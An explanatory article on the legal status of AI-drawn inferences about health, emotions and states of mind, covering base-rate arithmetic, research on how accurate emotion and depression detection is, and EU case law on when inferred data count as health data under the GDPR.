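# Legal status of AI inferences about health, emotions and mental states

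## Inferences, raw inputs and the laws that might cover them

An inference about a person is a conclusion that the person did not supply but that someone worked out from other data. It usually has some chance of being wrong. People have always drawn such inferences, but software now draws them in bulk, often from data with no obvious connection to the conclusion. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, reports that researchers had inferred depression from Twitter use and Parkinson's disease from how people use a search engine, and that Facebook had begun trying to detect imminent suicide attempts.

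The raw inputs to an inference are the data it is drawn from, such as a purchase, a message, a voice recording or a video. Privacy law has many rules about inputs, including who may collect them and for what purpose. It is less clear whether the law also protects people against the conclusions drawn from them. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law concentrates on inputs and gives people much weaker control over inferences.

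In the European Union, the main laws that bear on the question are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a general privacy law that took effect in 2018, and the AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems. In the United States, the rules are split among the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) for medical information, federal consumer protection law, and state statutes on health data and biometrics.

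### Provided, observed and inferred data

People provide some data knowingly, for instance when they type their age into a form or answer a survey. Other data come from observing them, as when a phone logs its location, a website records clicks or a camera films a corridor. Companies produce a third kind, inferred data, by analysing the data they already have.

European regulators had to distinguish inferences from raw inputs because the GDPR's right to move personal data from one service to another covers only data that people "provided". The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body of data protection regulators, read that word broadly in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016). It included observed data, such as a search history or the heartbeat that a wearable device tracks, but excluded what the company infers from that data, such as "the outcome of an assessment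 regarding the health of a user". A runner can therefore take her heartbeat data to a rival app but cannot demand that the first app also transfer its assessment of her heart. She can still ask to see that assessment under a separate right of access.

The three kinds of data also differ in how aware people are of them. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* reproduces a scheme by Martin Abrams that rates this awareness. It is high for provided data, medium to low for observed data (medium for a loyalty card, low for security camera footage), and low for all inferred data, such as someone's estimated risk of developing a disease. This low awareness makes it hard for people to object to inferences about them.

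Abrams has a fourth category, derived data, for the results of simple arithmetic or sorting, such as a shopper's average spend per visit. The legal scholar Custers similarly divides inferences into precise ones, such as an age calculated from a date of birth, and estimates, such as happiness guessed from Facebook likes. The OECD treats derived and inferred data as one category, which is good enough for most legal purposes. But nearly all the hard cases involve estimates, because an estimate can be wrong even when every input is right.

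Sources also disagree about how to classify purchases. Abrams counts credit card purchases as provided data, while the Article 29 Working Party and *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* treat a transaction history as observed data. The disagreement matters little here, since a purchase is a raw input on either view. The distinction that matters is between raw inputs and inferences, and data brokers, the companies that trade in personal records, use it too. Holder (2022) quotes a description of the trade that distinguishes "actual data elements", such as a name or an age, from "derived data elements" that the brokers have added themselves.

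### From input to score, and from score to label

In the best-known commercial example, the American retailer Target asked a statistician, Andrew Pole, to find out which customers were pregnant, even if they did not want the company to know (Duhigg, 2012, *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*).

To learn which purchases indicated pregnancy, Pole studied women who had willingly disclosed their due dates on Target's baby-shower registry, looking at what they bought as the date approached. His team noticed that they bought larger quantities of unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. About 25 products, taken together, helped predict pregnancy. He then used them to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score for every regular female shopper in the national database, including women who had never joined the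 registry.

Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but declined to say which. In the article's most repeated anecdote, a father learns of his daughter's pregnancy after coupons arrive in the post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 170* notes that critics question both the story and how well the model could predict pregnancy. The method is ordinary statistics, though, and does not depend on the anecdote.

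One of the simplest models of this type is logistic regression. Each input has a weight, the model adds up the weights of whatever is present, and a formula squeezes the total *z* into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the weights that best fit the examples with known answers. In a made-up example, every shopper starts at −2.15. Unscented lotion adds 1.0, mineral supplements add 1.2 and very large bags of cotton balls add 0.8. A customer who buys all three has a total of 0.85, which the formula turns into a probability of about 0.70. Without the cotton balls, her probability would be 0.51, and with none of the products it would be 0.10. No single purchase is enough to support the conclusion, and plenty of people buy each item for other reasons.

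Software that works on voices, faces or text is far more complex, but its output is still often a score. It first has to turn sound, pictures or words into numbers, and it may have millions or billions of weights instead of four. A large language model can rate a message for signs of distress on request, without special training for that task.

An operator turns a score into a statement that somebody is pregnant or angry by picking a cut-off, which engineers call a classification threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, explains this with a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. The filter labels both as spam if the threshold is 0.5 but only the first if it is 0.95, even though the emails and the model are the same. Similarly, a system with a threshold of 0.5 would label a shopper who scores 0.7 "pregnant", while one with a threshold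 of 0.8 would label the same shopper "not pregnant".

Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (people who get the label wrongly) and usually more false negatives (people whom the system misses). A shop that posts a coupon to the wrong woman wastes postage or upsets someone. A service looking for users in danger of suicide may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one person, though a false alarm there can be serious too. The lesson from Google states plainly that the score is not the truth, and finding out how often such systems err in practice requires evidence.

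The operator can also skip the label and use the score "as is", in the words of an older Google lesson, for example as the estimated chance that a user will click on an advertisement. A retailer could send more baby coupons to customers with higher scores without ever storing the word "pregnant". This is awkward for lawyers because a rule that plainly covers the score, the label or the coupon may not cover the other two.

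Customers need not notice any of this. A Target executive told Duhigg that some women reacted badly to mailings full of baby products, so the company mixed in items that it knew a pregnant woman would not buy. It placed an advertisement for a lawn mower next to one for nappies so that the selection looked random.

### Four test cases

Four invented cases make it possible to compare the laws on the same facts.

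- The shop: a retailer's model gives a customer a 0.7 probability of pregnancy from her purchases.
- The call: voice software scores both a caller and the call-centre worker as angry.
- The chat: a classifier labels a chatbot user's typed messages as showing suicidal intent.
- The interview: hiring software scores a candidate's nervousness from video.

None of them establishes whether the software is right. The model's estimate leaves a 30 per cent chance that the customer in the shop is not pregnant.

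The software processes both voices on the call in the same way and reaches the same conclusion about each person. But their relations to the company differ, since the caller can hang up freely and the worker could lose their job by doing so.

In the chat example, the raw input is text that the user wrote deliberately, and it may come very close to stating the conclusion. A user who writes openly of planning to die has more or less disclosed the fact, unlike one whom the classifier flags for asking who would look after the dog. The chat example doesn't specify where in that range the messages fall. It also starts from a label, whereas the shop example starts from only a probability.

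Nervousness is very common in job interviews. An employer is unlikely to care about it for its own sake, so the score is presumably a proxy for something else, such as confidence with clients. The score would then be the first in a chain of inferences, each with its own chance of error.

### Health states, emotions and other states of mind

These cases involve more than one type of conclusion, and the differences matter because a law may cover one type but not a closely related one.

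A health state is a condition of the body or mind, such as pregnancy, depression or an injury. An emotion is a fairly brief reaction, usually to something specific, such as a caller's anger about a bill. A mood lasts longer and doesn't have to be about anything, such as when someone is irritable all week. An intention is a plan or resolve to do something. A personality trait is a lasting disposition, such as being short-tempered or shy.

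Regulators and industry groups already use parts of this vocabulary. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret some of the AI Act's bans, treat anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust as emotional states, but pain and fatigue as physical ones, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, lists intent and personality separately as types of inferred data. It uses "intent" in the marketing sense of wanting to buy a product, which shows in site searches and downloads. The intention in the chat is much more serious, but in both cases the inference is a guess about what a person will do, based on what the person has typed.

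The types overlap. If the candidate in the interview is tense because of the questions, that is an emotion. If she has been on edge for days, it is a mood. She may be an anxious person by temperament, which is a trait, or she may have an anxiety disorder, which is a health state. All four can look much the same on video, and a nervousness score does not distinguish between them. Suicidal intent is an intention by name, but many people would also see it as a sign of illness. Depression is a health state that typically involves low mood. A lawyer who has to classify an inference may therefore find the software's own label a poor guide.

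### What a law can attach to

Lawmakers can limit what companies do with personal information based on the kind of information, who holds it, or what the holder uses it for. Most statutes combine these criteria, but each statute tends to rely mainly on one.

The GDPR's rules depend mainly on the kind of information. It applies to personal data in general and sets stricter terms for special categories, including health data. HIPAA's rules depend mainly on who holds the information, and they bind health plans, health care clearinghouses, health care providers and the companies that handle medical information for them. The AI Act's rules depend mainly on use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act bans the use of emotion recognition systems only in certain settings. US state health-data laws depend mainly on the kind of information, and several of them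 cover health information held by companies outside HIPAA. Biometric statutes also depend on the kind of information, but they are much narrower, covering only listed physical measurements such as a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry.

Inferences pose a different problem for each approach. If a rule depends on who holds the data, the content hardly matters. For example, HIPAA covers a blood-pressure reading in a hospital's file but not the same reading in the patient's own diary. If a rule depends on how a system is used, the same software can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another, and much depends on how the operator describes its purpose.

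A rule based on the kind of information looks the most natural, but someone must then classify each piece of information. This is much easier for a diagnosis than for a shopping basket that yields a diagnosis only after a model has analysed it, or for a probability that may be wrong. The American privacy scholar Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, considers this difficulty fatal to such rules. He argues that looking at the data alone reveals nothing useful for regulation, and that the law should be based on harm and risk instead.

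## How accurately software infers health and emotion

Many legal arguments about inferences depend on how often the software is right. A single accuracy figure is rarely enough to judge this, because it combines false positives with false negatives, and because the chance that a given inference is correct depends heavily on how common the condition is.

### Error rates and base rates

Researchers measure a classifier's performance by its sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

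Suppose a chatbot company runs a depression classifier with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity on 1,000 users, 50 of whom have depression. The classifier flags 40 of the 50 users with depression and 95 of the 950 without it. Of the 135 users flagged, 40 have depression, or about 30 per cent.

The result tends to surprise people because both rates sound good. Users without depression outnumber those with it by 19 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more false flags than a high success rate among the 50 users with depression produces correct ones. Overall accuracy hides this. The classifier is right about 895 of the 1,000 users, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 950.

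If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the prevalence (the share of people who have the condition), the chance that a flag is right is:

s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

With the same classifier, prevalence alone changes the answer enormously:

| Users with depression, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
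| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The software could therefore be useful in a psychiatric clinic and still mislabel most of the people it flags on a general chat service. Suicidal intent, the conclusion in the chat example, is rarer than depression. If one user in 1,000 had it, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If 50 users in 1,000 were depressed, raising specificity to 99 per cent would make about 81 per cent of depression flags correct. But an operator who does this by raising the threshold will usually miss more of the depressed users.

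The 30 per cent figure describes the flagged users as a group, and the company can't tell from it which 40 of the 135 are depressed. Flagged users are still six times as likely to be depressed as users in general, which is enough for deciding where to place advertisements. Similarly, if the shop's scores are well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 customers who score 0.7 are pregnant, and posting coupons to all 100 may pay off. To establish that a particular customer is pregnant, somebody would have to ask her or see a test. A database entry that reads "pregnant" or "depressed" doesn't distinguish a probable condition from an established one. Whether the law protects people whom such an entry describes wrongly is a separate question.

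### From a face or a voice to a feeling

Inferences about pregnancy can be checked with a test, and inferences about depression against diagnostic criteria, but emotions have no such standard. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that no measurement of the body or brain reliably tells one emotion from another. Researchers therefore compare software's inferences with human judgements, either what observers think a person feels or what the person reports feeling. The software matches observers' judgements far better than it matches self-reports.

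Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on the common belief that each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. They set four conditions for inferring anger from a scowl: people must scowl reliably when angry, they must seldom scowl otherwise, both patterns must hold across situations and cultures, and there must be good evidence that the people studied really were angry. They assessed only the first three conditions because hardly any research had addressed the fourth.

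The largest pooled analysis in the review covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, with a range from 11 to 35 per cent for individual emotions. For scowling in anger, Barrett gives a figure of about 25 per cent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. These figures correspond to sensitivity in the calculation above. Most of the studies did not report the other main input, which is how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

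Software could already detect a scowl fairly well. It agreed with expert coders of facial movements more than 90 per cent of the time in ideal laboratory conditions, but accuracy fell below 83 per cent when 38 algorithms analysed everyday images. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the software detects facial movements and that companies were wrong to present the results as emotions.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and reported 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) found that even when actors responded to detailed scenarios, only their portrayals of fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity.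 Both findings can be true, because facial expressions may carry information about feelings on average across tens of thousands of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels.

Recent models agree well with human observers about which emotions a face appears to express. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that process both images and text on 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.202 across all 40 emotions and at 0.468 for the five on which they agreed most. For those five, the models agreed with an individual expert at 0.553 on average. An earlier evaluation had put such models close to chance, largely because of how it asked for their answers.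 The experts' ratings record only what a face appears to express, and the people in the portraits do not exist, so the study could not test whether models can tell what someone feels.

Software can also score highly at recognising emotion in speech. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) reports that an OpenAI audio model identified the emotion in up to 90.7 per cent of recordings in one collection, where speakers delivered sentences written to express a particular emotion. Across acted, conversational and spontaneous speech, the models tested made more errors when the words and the tone of voice conveyed different emotions, as they would if a caller used polite words in a furious tone.

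Accuracy also varies with the emotion. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (2026), the best model recognised 85 per cent of positive bodily gestures but only 59 per cent of negative ones, while people recognised about 76 per cent of each. Anger and nervousness, the emotions inferred in the call and the interview, are both negative.

The results look much worse when software is compared with people's reports of their own feelings. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' own ratings, again on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For unscripted monologues, a speech model estimated how calm or excited speakers were. Its estimates scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own. Estimates of how positive or negative the speakers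 felt matched their own ratings better, at about 0.3 for most models, and agreement rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered a great deal to the speaker. So a voice can reveal something about a feeling, but a system would need a way to detect when that evidence is reliable.

In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people talk to a robot and then say how they felt. A small face-reading network matched their answers 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. GPT-4, working from their words, matched them 45 per cent of the time. When participants said they had been attentive, the face reader classified them as disgusted in 62.5 per cent of cases, apparently because people look stern when they concentrate. The sample was small and neither system is recent, but the same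 error could affect candidates in video interviews, who are likely to be concentrating.

Human readers also do poorly by this standard. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Language models from 2023 and 2024 scored 0.40 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions. Human readers scored 0.32 if they shared the author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 if they differed on at least two of these.

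Newer models will probably read expressions even better, but that alone won't let them reliably infer feelings, because a model that perfectly copies observers' judgments also copies their mistakes. More context might help. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining many weak signals and studying each person separately over time, but a system that does this has to collect much more data about each person, which is a drawback for privacy. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still treats variation between people and contexts as one of the field's central challenges.

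### Depression from speech

Researchers have a firmer standard of comparison for depression, usually a questionnaire, but the choice of questionnaire can decide whether a model appears to work. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (2026) applied an existing voice model to pregnant participants and compared its scores with two questionnaires. The study reports AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person without depression. AUC does not depend on a threshold, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

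The model scored 0.645 against one questionnaire and 0.510 against the other, using the same recordings. The first questionnaire focuses on psychological symptoms, while the second also covers physical symptoms, which pregnancy can cause on its own. A second model, which the researchers trained on pregnant women, did no better than chance on any group they tested.

The results of a Brazilian study are more encouraging. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* (2026) used voice messages in which people described their past week or counted from one to ten, and it reports accuracy comparable to that of the PHQ-9, a standard depression screening questionnaire. The paper notes that sample diversity and control over recording conditions were limited. Matching a screening questionnaire is also a less demanding test than matching a clinician's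 diagnosis.

Much of the field rests on limited evidence. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research as mainly small feasibility or pilot studies in highly controlled settings. The 2025 study took place in a large American health system and had co-authors from Ellipsis Health, which sells the technology. Good results from volunteers in a quiet room are weak evidence that the same model would be accurate across all calls to an insurer, where the recordings and the prevalence of depression will differ.

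### Personal attributes from text

General language models can also profile people from their writing. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time overall, from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex. In an illustration of the method, it placed a commuter in Melbourne because they complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with that city.

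The researchers labelled the Reddit profiles themselves, without asking the users for the correct answers, and kept only the labels of which they were at least "quite certain". The 85.5 per cent figure therefore measures agreement with careful human readers on attributes that those readers could work out, and is weak evidence of accuracy on profiles with fainter clues. Health was not among the eight attributes.

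Two other findings from Staab and colleagues matter more for the law. The models needed about one hundredth of the money and one 240th of the time that human profilers did. When the researchers used a commercial anonymisation tool to remove direct references to places and other personal details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent before. This result is relevant to whether rules about raw inputs can prevent inferences.

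Later studies with other inputs and standards give more modest results. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) had a language model infer people's traits from the advertisements they saw online, and compared its guesses with what those people reported about themselves. Google's Gemini chose the right age bracket 41 per cent of the time, about twice as often as a guess based on census data, and on average it was less than one bracket out. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the model Kimi inferred traits from users' conversations. For every trait except gender and English proficiency, it did no better than always naming the most common group. It too often guessed that users were male, aged 18 to 34 and native speakers.

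### What a chatbot represents about its user

A chatbot may also hold information about its user that never appears in its answers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about a user during their interaction.

Researchers look for such inferences with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the user's gender, from the numbers that a language model's layers produce as it processes text. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on a version of Meta's Llama 2 that predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. These probes used the numbers produced after a prompt that asked the model about the user. Probes that used the numbers from the end of the user's own message were 91 to 96 per cent accurate.

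*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a program using only the frequency of words and letter sequences, with no language model, did almost exactly as well as the probes, scoring 98 per cent for age and 92 per cent for gender. The wording of the role-played users had revealed their age and gender. The probes might only have picked up that wording, so their accuracy does not establish whether Llama had formed a view of its user. Researchers would need conversations without such cues to find out.

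Other evidence is suggestive. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes on some of the later layers of Gemma and Llama models generally predicted users' demographics better than simple guessing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces which internal units contribute to a model's answer. In one test, a user said they liked the gym and heavy weights, and the model had to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style information box. This set-up, described in the paper as relatively contrived, forces the model to produce an inference that might otherwise never have appeared in its output.

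These experiments concern demographic attributes, and it is not yet known whether chatbots represent a user's depression or anger in the same way. If an inference stays inside the model, the user has no label to find. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of demographic guesses from single questions, warns that once a model outputs a label, other systems may log it or act on it, building profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of.

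## When an inference is health data under the GDPR

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits companies and public bodies from processing health data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies, so the prohibition covers any inference that counts as health data. Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as "personal data related to the physical or mental health of a natural person" that "reveal information about his or her health status", including data about the health care someone receives. The prohibition also covers genetic data and data about a person's ethnic origin, religion, politics, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It covers biometric data only when they are processed to identify someone uniquely.

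Recital 35, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, expands on the definition of health data. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024) sets out its text. Health data can concern a person's past, current or future health, and they include information on a disease, a disability, a "disease risk" or a "physiological or biomedical state", whatever the source. Pregnancy is plainly a physiological state, though it isn't a disease. A risk is a probability, so the drafters had more than established facts in mind. Because the source doesn't matter, a supermarket can hold health data, as a hospital can.

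The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a narrow reading of "reveal" in three judgments between 2022 and 2024. The wording alone leaves room to argue that a diagnosis reveals someone's health status but data that only hint at a condition, such as the contents of a shopping basket, do not.

### Three judgments on indirect disclosure

In *OT* (C-184/20), the CJEU held in 2022 that publishing data from which readers could deduce something about a person's sexual orientation was processing of special category data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required people who ran bodies that received public funds to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader who sees a man named as another man's partner can deduce something about the sexual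 orientation of both.

The reasoning of *OT* extends to health data, although the case was about sexual orientation. Article 9(1) refers to data "revealing" some traits, such as religion, but data "concerning" others, such as health. "Concerning" seems to require a more direct link, which would mean that an indirect clue counts for religion but not for health. The Court rejected this distinction because the definition of health data itself uses the word "reveal", and because leaving out indirect disclosure would weaken the protection that Article 9 is meant to give.

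In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the German competition authority had objected to how Facebook collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked the data to their accounts. The CJEU held in 2023 that Article 9 applies if such data can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. Visiting a website may be enough, even if the user types nothing there.

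Even if a depression classifier is often wrong, Article 9 protects the users it flags wrongly as much as those it flags correctly, because each flag conveys information about a named person's mental health, whether or not that information is true.

The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether Facebook's data revealed anything sensitive. Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*, complains that this gave companies little guidance. Someone may read about depression because she has it, because her brother has it or because she is writing an essay. Athanasios Rantos was the advocate general in the case, a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule. In a passage that JD Supra quotes, he questioned whether it is relevant "(or always possible)" to distinguish being interested in a subject from belonging to the sensitive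 category.

The third judgment, the CJEU's *ND v DR* (2024), is usually called *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) after the German pharmacy involved. The pharmacy used Amazon to sell pharmacy-only medicines that need no prescription. A rival pharmacist sued under unfair competition law, arguing that the pharmacy was processing customers' health data without their consent. The data were the name, delivery address and product details that any online order contains.

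The German court was concerned that, without a prescription, nobody can be sure that the customer is the patient. The CJEU still held that the order was health data, because it links an identifiable person to a medicine and its therapeutic uses. Data count as health data if somebody could learn about a person's health from them through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction", and there need only be "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer. If it is for someone else, the order may reveal information about that person's health instead, for example when the parcel goes to their home or the customer mentions a relative by name.

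The Court did not put a number on "a certain degree of probability".

### The Advocate General's test and a limit from 2026

Advocate General Szpunar had recommended a narrower test in *Lindenapotheke*. According to *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, by the German law firm Härting, the test is whether the content of the data and all the circumstances of the processing support a conclusion about someone's health with some degree of certainty. Under this test, the pharmacy's order data fell outside Article 9, because people often buy non-prescription medicines to have on hand or for somebody else.

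If a customer orders hay fever tablets in January, the order is health data under the Court's test because the product treats hay fever and the order carries a name. Under Szpunar's test, the time of year and the possibility that the tablets are for someone else both count against that conclusion. The Court's test is much easier to apply, at least in a pharmacy, where every order for a medicine is health data. Szpunar's test fits the evidence better but requires a judgement about each set of circumstances. The company makes that judgement first, and it has an interest in the answer.

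In July 2026, the CJEU made context relevant again to some extent. Four Austrian athletes had objected to the online publication of their doping bans. In *NADA Austria and Others* (2026), the Court held that the bare fact of a violation and a ban is not, in principle, health data. Naming the banned substance is also "generally insufficient", but may be sufficient in combination with other information about the athlete. The Court gives the example of someone who takes a substance because of a specific medical condition without having applied for permission to use it as treatment. The Dutch consultancy ICTRecht concludes in its *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) that the same information can be neutral or sensitive depending on the setting.

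Under *Lindenapotheke*, hay fever tablets in a parcel are health data, but under *NADA Austria* a named drug in an athlete's body generally is not. The reason may be that the Court tolerates uncertainty about the person more readily than uncertainty about the link to health. A medicine from a pharmacy almost certainly relates to somebody's health, and the doubt in *Lindenapotheke* was about whose. An athlete may take a banned substance purely to win, so the doubt in *NADA Austria* was about whether the information concerned a health condition at all. The judges did not give this explanation, and a later case could prove it wrong.

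### Bread, gyms, clinics and the shop

Härting expects the case law to cover ordinary products such as glasses and gluten-free food. Glasses are the easier example, since hardly anyone orders prescription lenses without needing them. People buy gluten-free bread because they have coeliac disease, because a guest does, or because they think it is healthier, so a single loaf resembles the athlete's banned substance more than the pharmacy order. Two years of loyalty-card records without any ordinary bread, pasta or beer would be stronger evidence of coeliac disease.

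A gym membership does not ordinarily count as information about health status, because it mostly shows that someone exercises or intends to. Enrolment in a class for people recovering from heart attacks would count, because the class is for people with a particular condition.

Whether a location trace is health data depends on how precise it is and whether the visits repeat. A trace of a phone passing a dialysis centre on a bus reveals nothing about the owner's health, but a trace that places the phone inside the centre for four hours, three times a week, strongly suggests that the owner is a patient, though the owner might instead drive patients there. The Court has accepted that a visit to a website can reveal sensitive information even if the user enters nothing, and it's hard to see why a visit to a clinic should get less protection.

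On the Court's reading, the shop's 0.7 probability of pregnancy is health data because it is an estimate of a physiological state, and the 30 per cent chance of error makes no difference. The label "pregnant" is health data for the same reason. A mailing list for baby coupons that never mentions pregnancy is very probably health data too if the retailer puts only high-scoring customers on it, because anyone who knows how the list was made can infer that those customers were scored as likely to be pregnant. Szpunar's test would give the retailer more room to argue that these are not health data, though that argument looks weak for a model built to detect pregnancy.

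The GDPR's definition of health data refers to health status, not illness, so there is a good argument that a score of 0.1, meaning a customer is probably not pregnant, is health data too. In practice, the retailer needs an exception under Article 9(2) for every customer, because it has to run the model on all of them to find out who scores high.

A court would very likely treat the label of suicidal intent in the chat as health data because it reveals so much about the user's mental health. The user's own messages may qualify even before a classifier processes them. Whether anger in the call and nervousness in the interview count as health data is harder to decide, since a passing feeling is not normally a health status.

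### Inferences that nobody draws

Suppose a second retailer keeps the same purchase records as the shop but has no pregnancy model and does not want one. Read literally, the judgments make its records health data too, because the test is what the data can reveal, whatever the company's purpose. The ruling in *Lindenapotheke* did not depend on the pharmacist ever having thought about a customer's illness. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a scholarly commentary on the judgment, calls this approach the "capability test".

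The Court has not decided whether to count only what an ordinary reader could deduce from the data, or also what the company could deduce with its own tools, or even what the best software on the market could deduce. In *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*, any adult could have made the deduction from the data and some general knowledge. But deducing a pregnancy from purchases of unscented lotion and a mineral supplement requires a model like Target's.

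Under the broadest of these options, the category of health data would grow whenever models improve. A company's records could become health data because another company released a better model.

Two passages weigh against that result. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU told the German court to establish whether the data "actually allow such information to be revealed". In *NADA Austria*, it held that the name of a substance could count as health data only when combined with other information about the person. Both suggest that the deduction must be realistically possible, not just theoretically possible. So the second retailer's records of lotion and cotton balls are probably ordinary personal data, while its record of someone who bought three pregnancy tests and then folic acid is probably health data. A retailer that builds or buys the model can't plausibly say that the deduction is only theoretical.

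### What classification requires

The main effect of classifying an inference as health data is that the justifications businesses use most are no longer enough on their own. A company may process ordinary personal data because it needs them to perform a contract, or because it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests. Neither reason is among the exceptions in Article 9(2), so a company that relies on one of them may process health data only if an Article 9 exception also applies.

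Explicit consent is the realistic exception for most commercial inferences. The CJEU explained in *Lindenapotheke* that people must first receive an accurate, complete and easily understandable account of what the company will do with the data and why. A retailer inferring pregnancy could not rely on a clause about "personalising your experience". It would have to ask something like "May we estimate from your purchases whether you are pregnant?" People can also withdraw their consent at any time.

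If asked for explicit consent, many customers would refuse, and the question would stop the method from working on some of the others. Target disguised its baby advertisements so that customers would not notice the inference, which it could not have kept secret while asking for their explicit consent to it.

The remaining exceptions are narrow. One covers medical diagnosis and health care, so a clinic can rely on it but a retailer cannot. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU limited this exception to cases where people clearly chose to make the data accessible to the general public, and held that merely visiting a website is not such a choice. The exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law.

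The exception for saving lives is difficult to apply to a chat, because it covers only people who are physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a user who is typing messages can usually answer a request for consent. An operator that wants to look for suicidal intent would be safer asking for explicit consent at sign-up or relying on a national law that authorises the check.

As the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special category data, and allows no exceptions. A marketplace that hosts other sellers therefore could not use a pregnancy score to target advertisements, even at customers who had consented. A retailer that sells only its own stock is not an online platform under the act, so it would need to comply only with the GDPR.

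### Whether the rule covers too much

Critics make a serious argument that the case law could turn records of ordinary purchases into sensitive data. Baker McKenzie warns that sellers of halal and kosher food may be processing sensitive data whenever they ship an order, and Härting gives the example of a politician's biography. The seller needs the data to deliver the order, yet would also have to obtain explicit consent, which the customer could withdraw after the parcel had left. Härting thinks ordinary shoppers could not understand this requirement. It can also increase how much data is collected, since a parent who buys medicine for a child may have to name the child so that the consent covers the right person.

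Requiring shops to get explicit consent to sell cough sweets would also weaken protection for the people who need it, because customers would learn to click through the request and would do the same when a company asks to profile them for depression. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* raises a different concern, that the deterrent effect on businesses may be excessive. Solove, who wants the law to depend on harm and risk, would say that the underlying problem is having a list of sensitive data at all.

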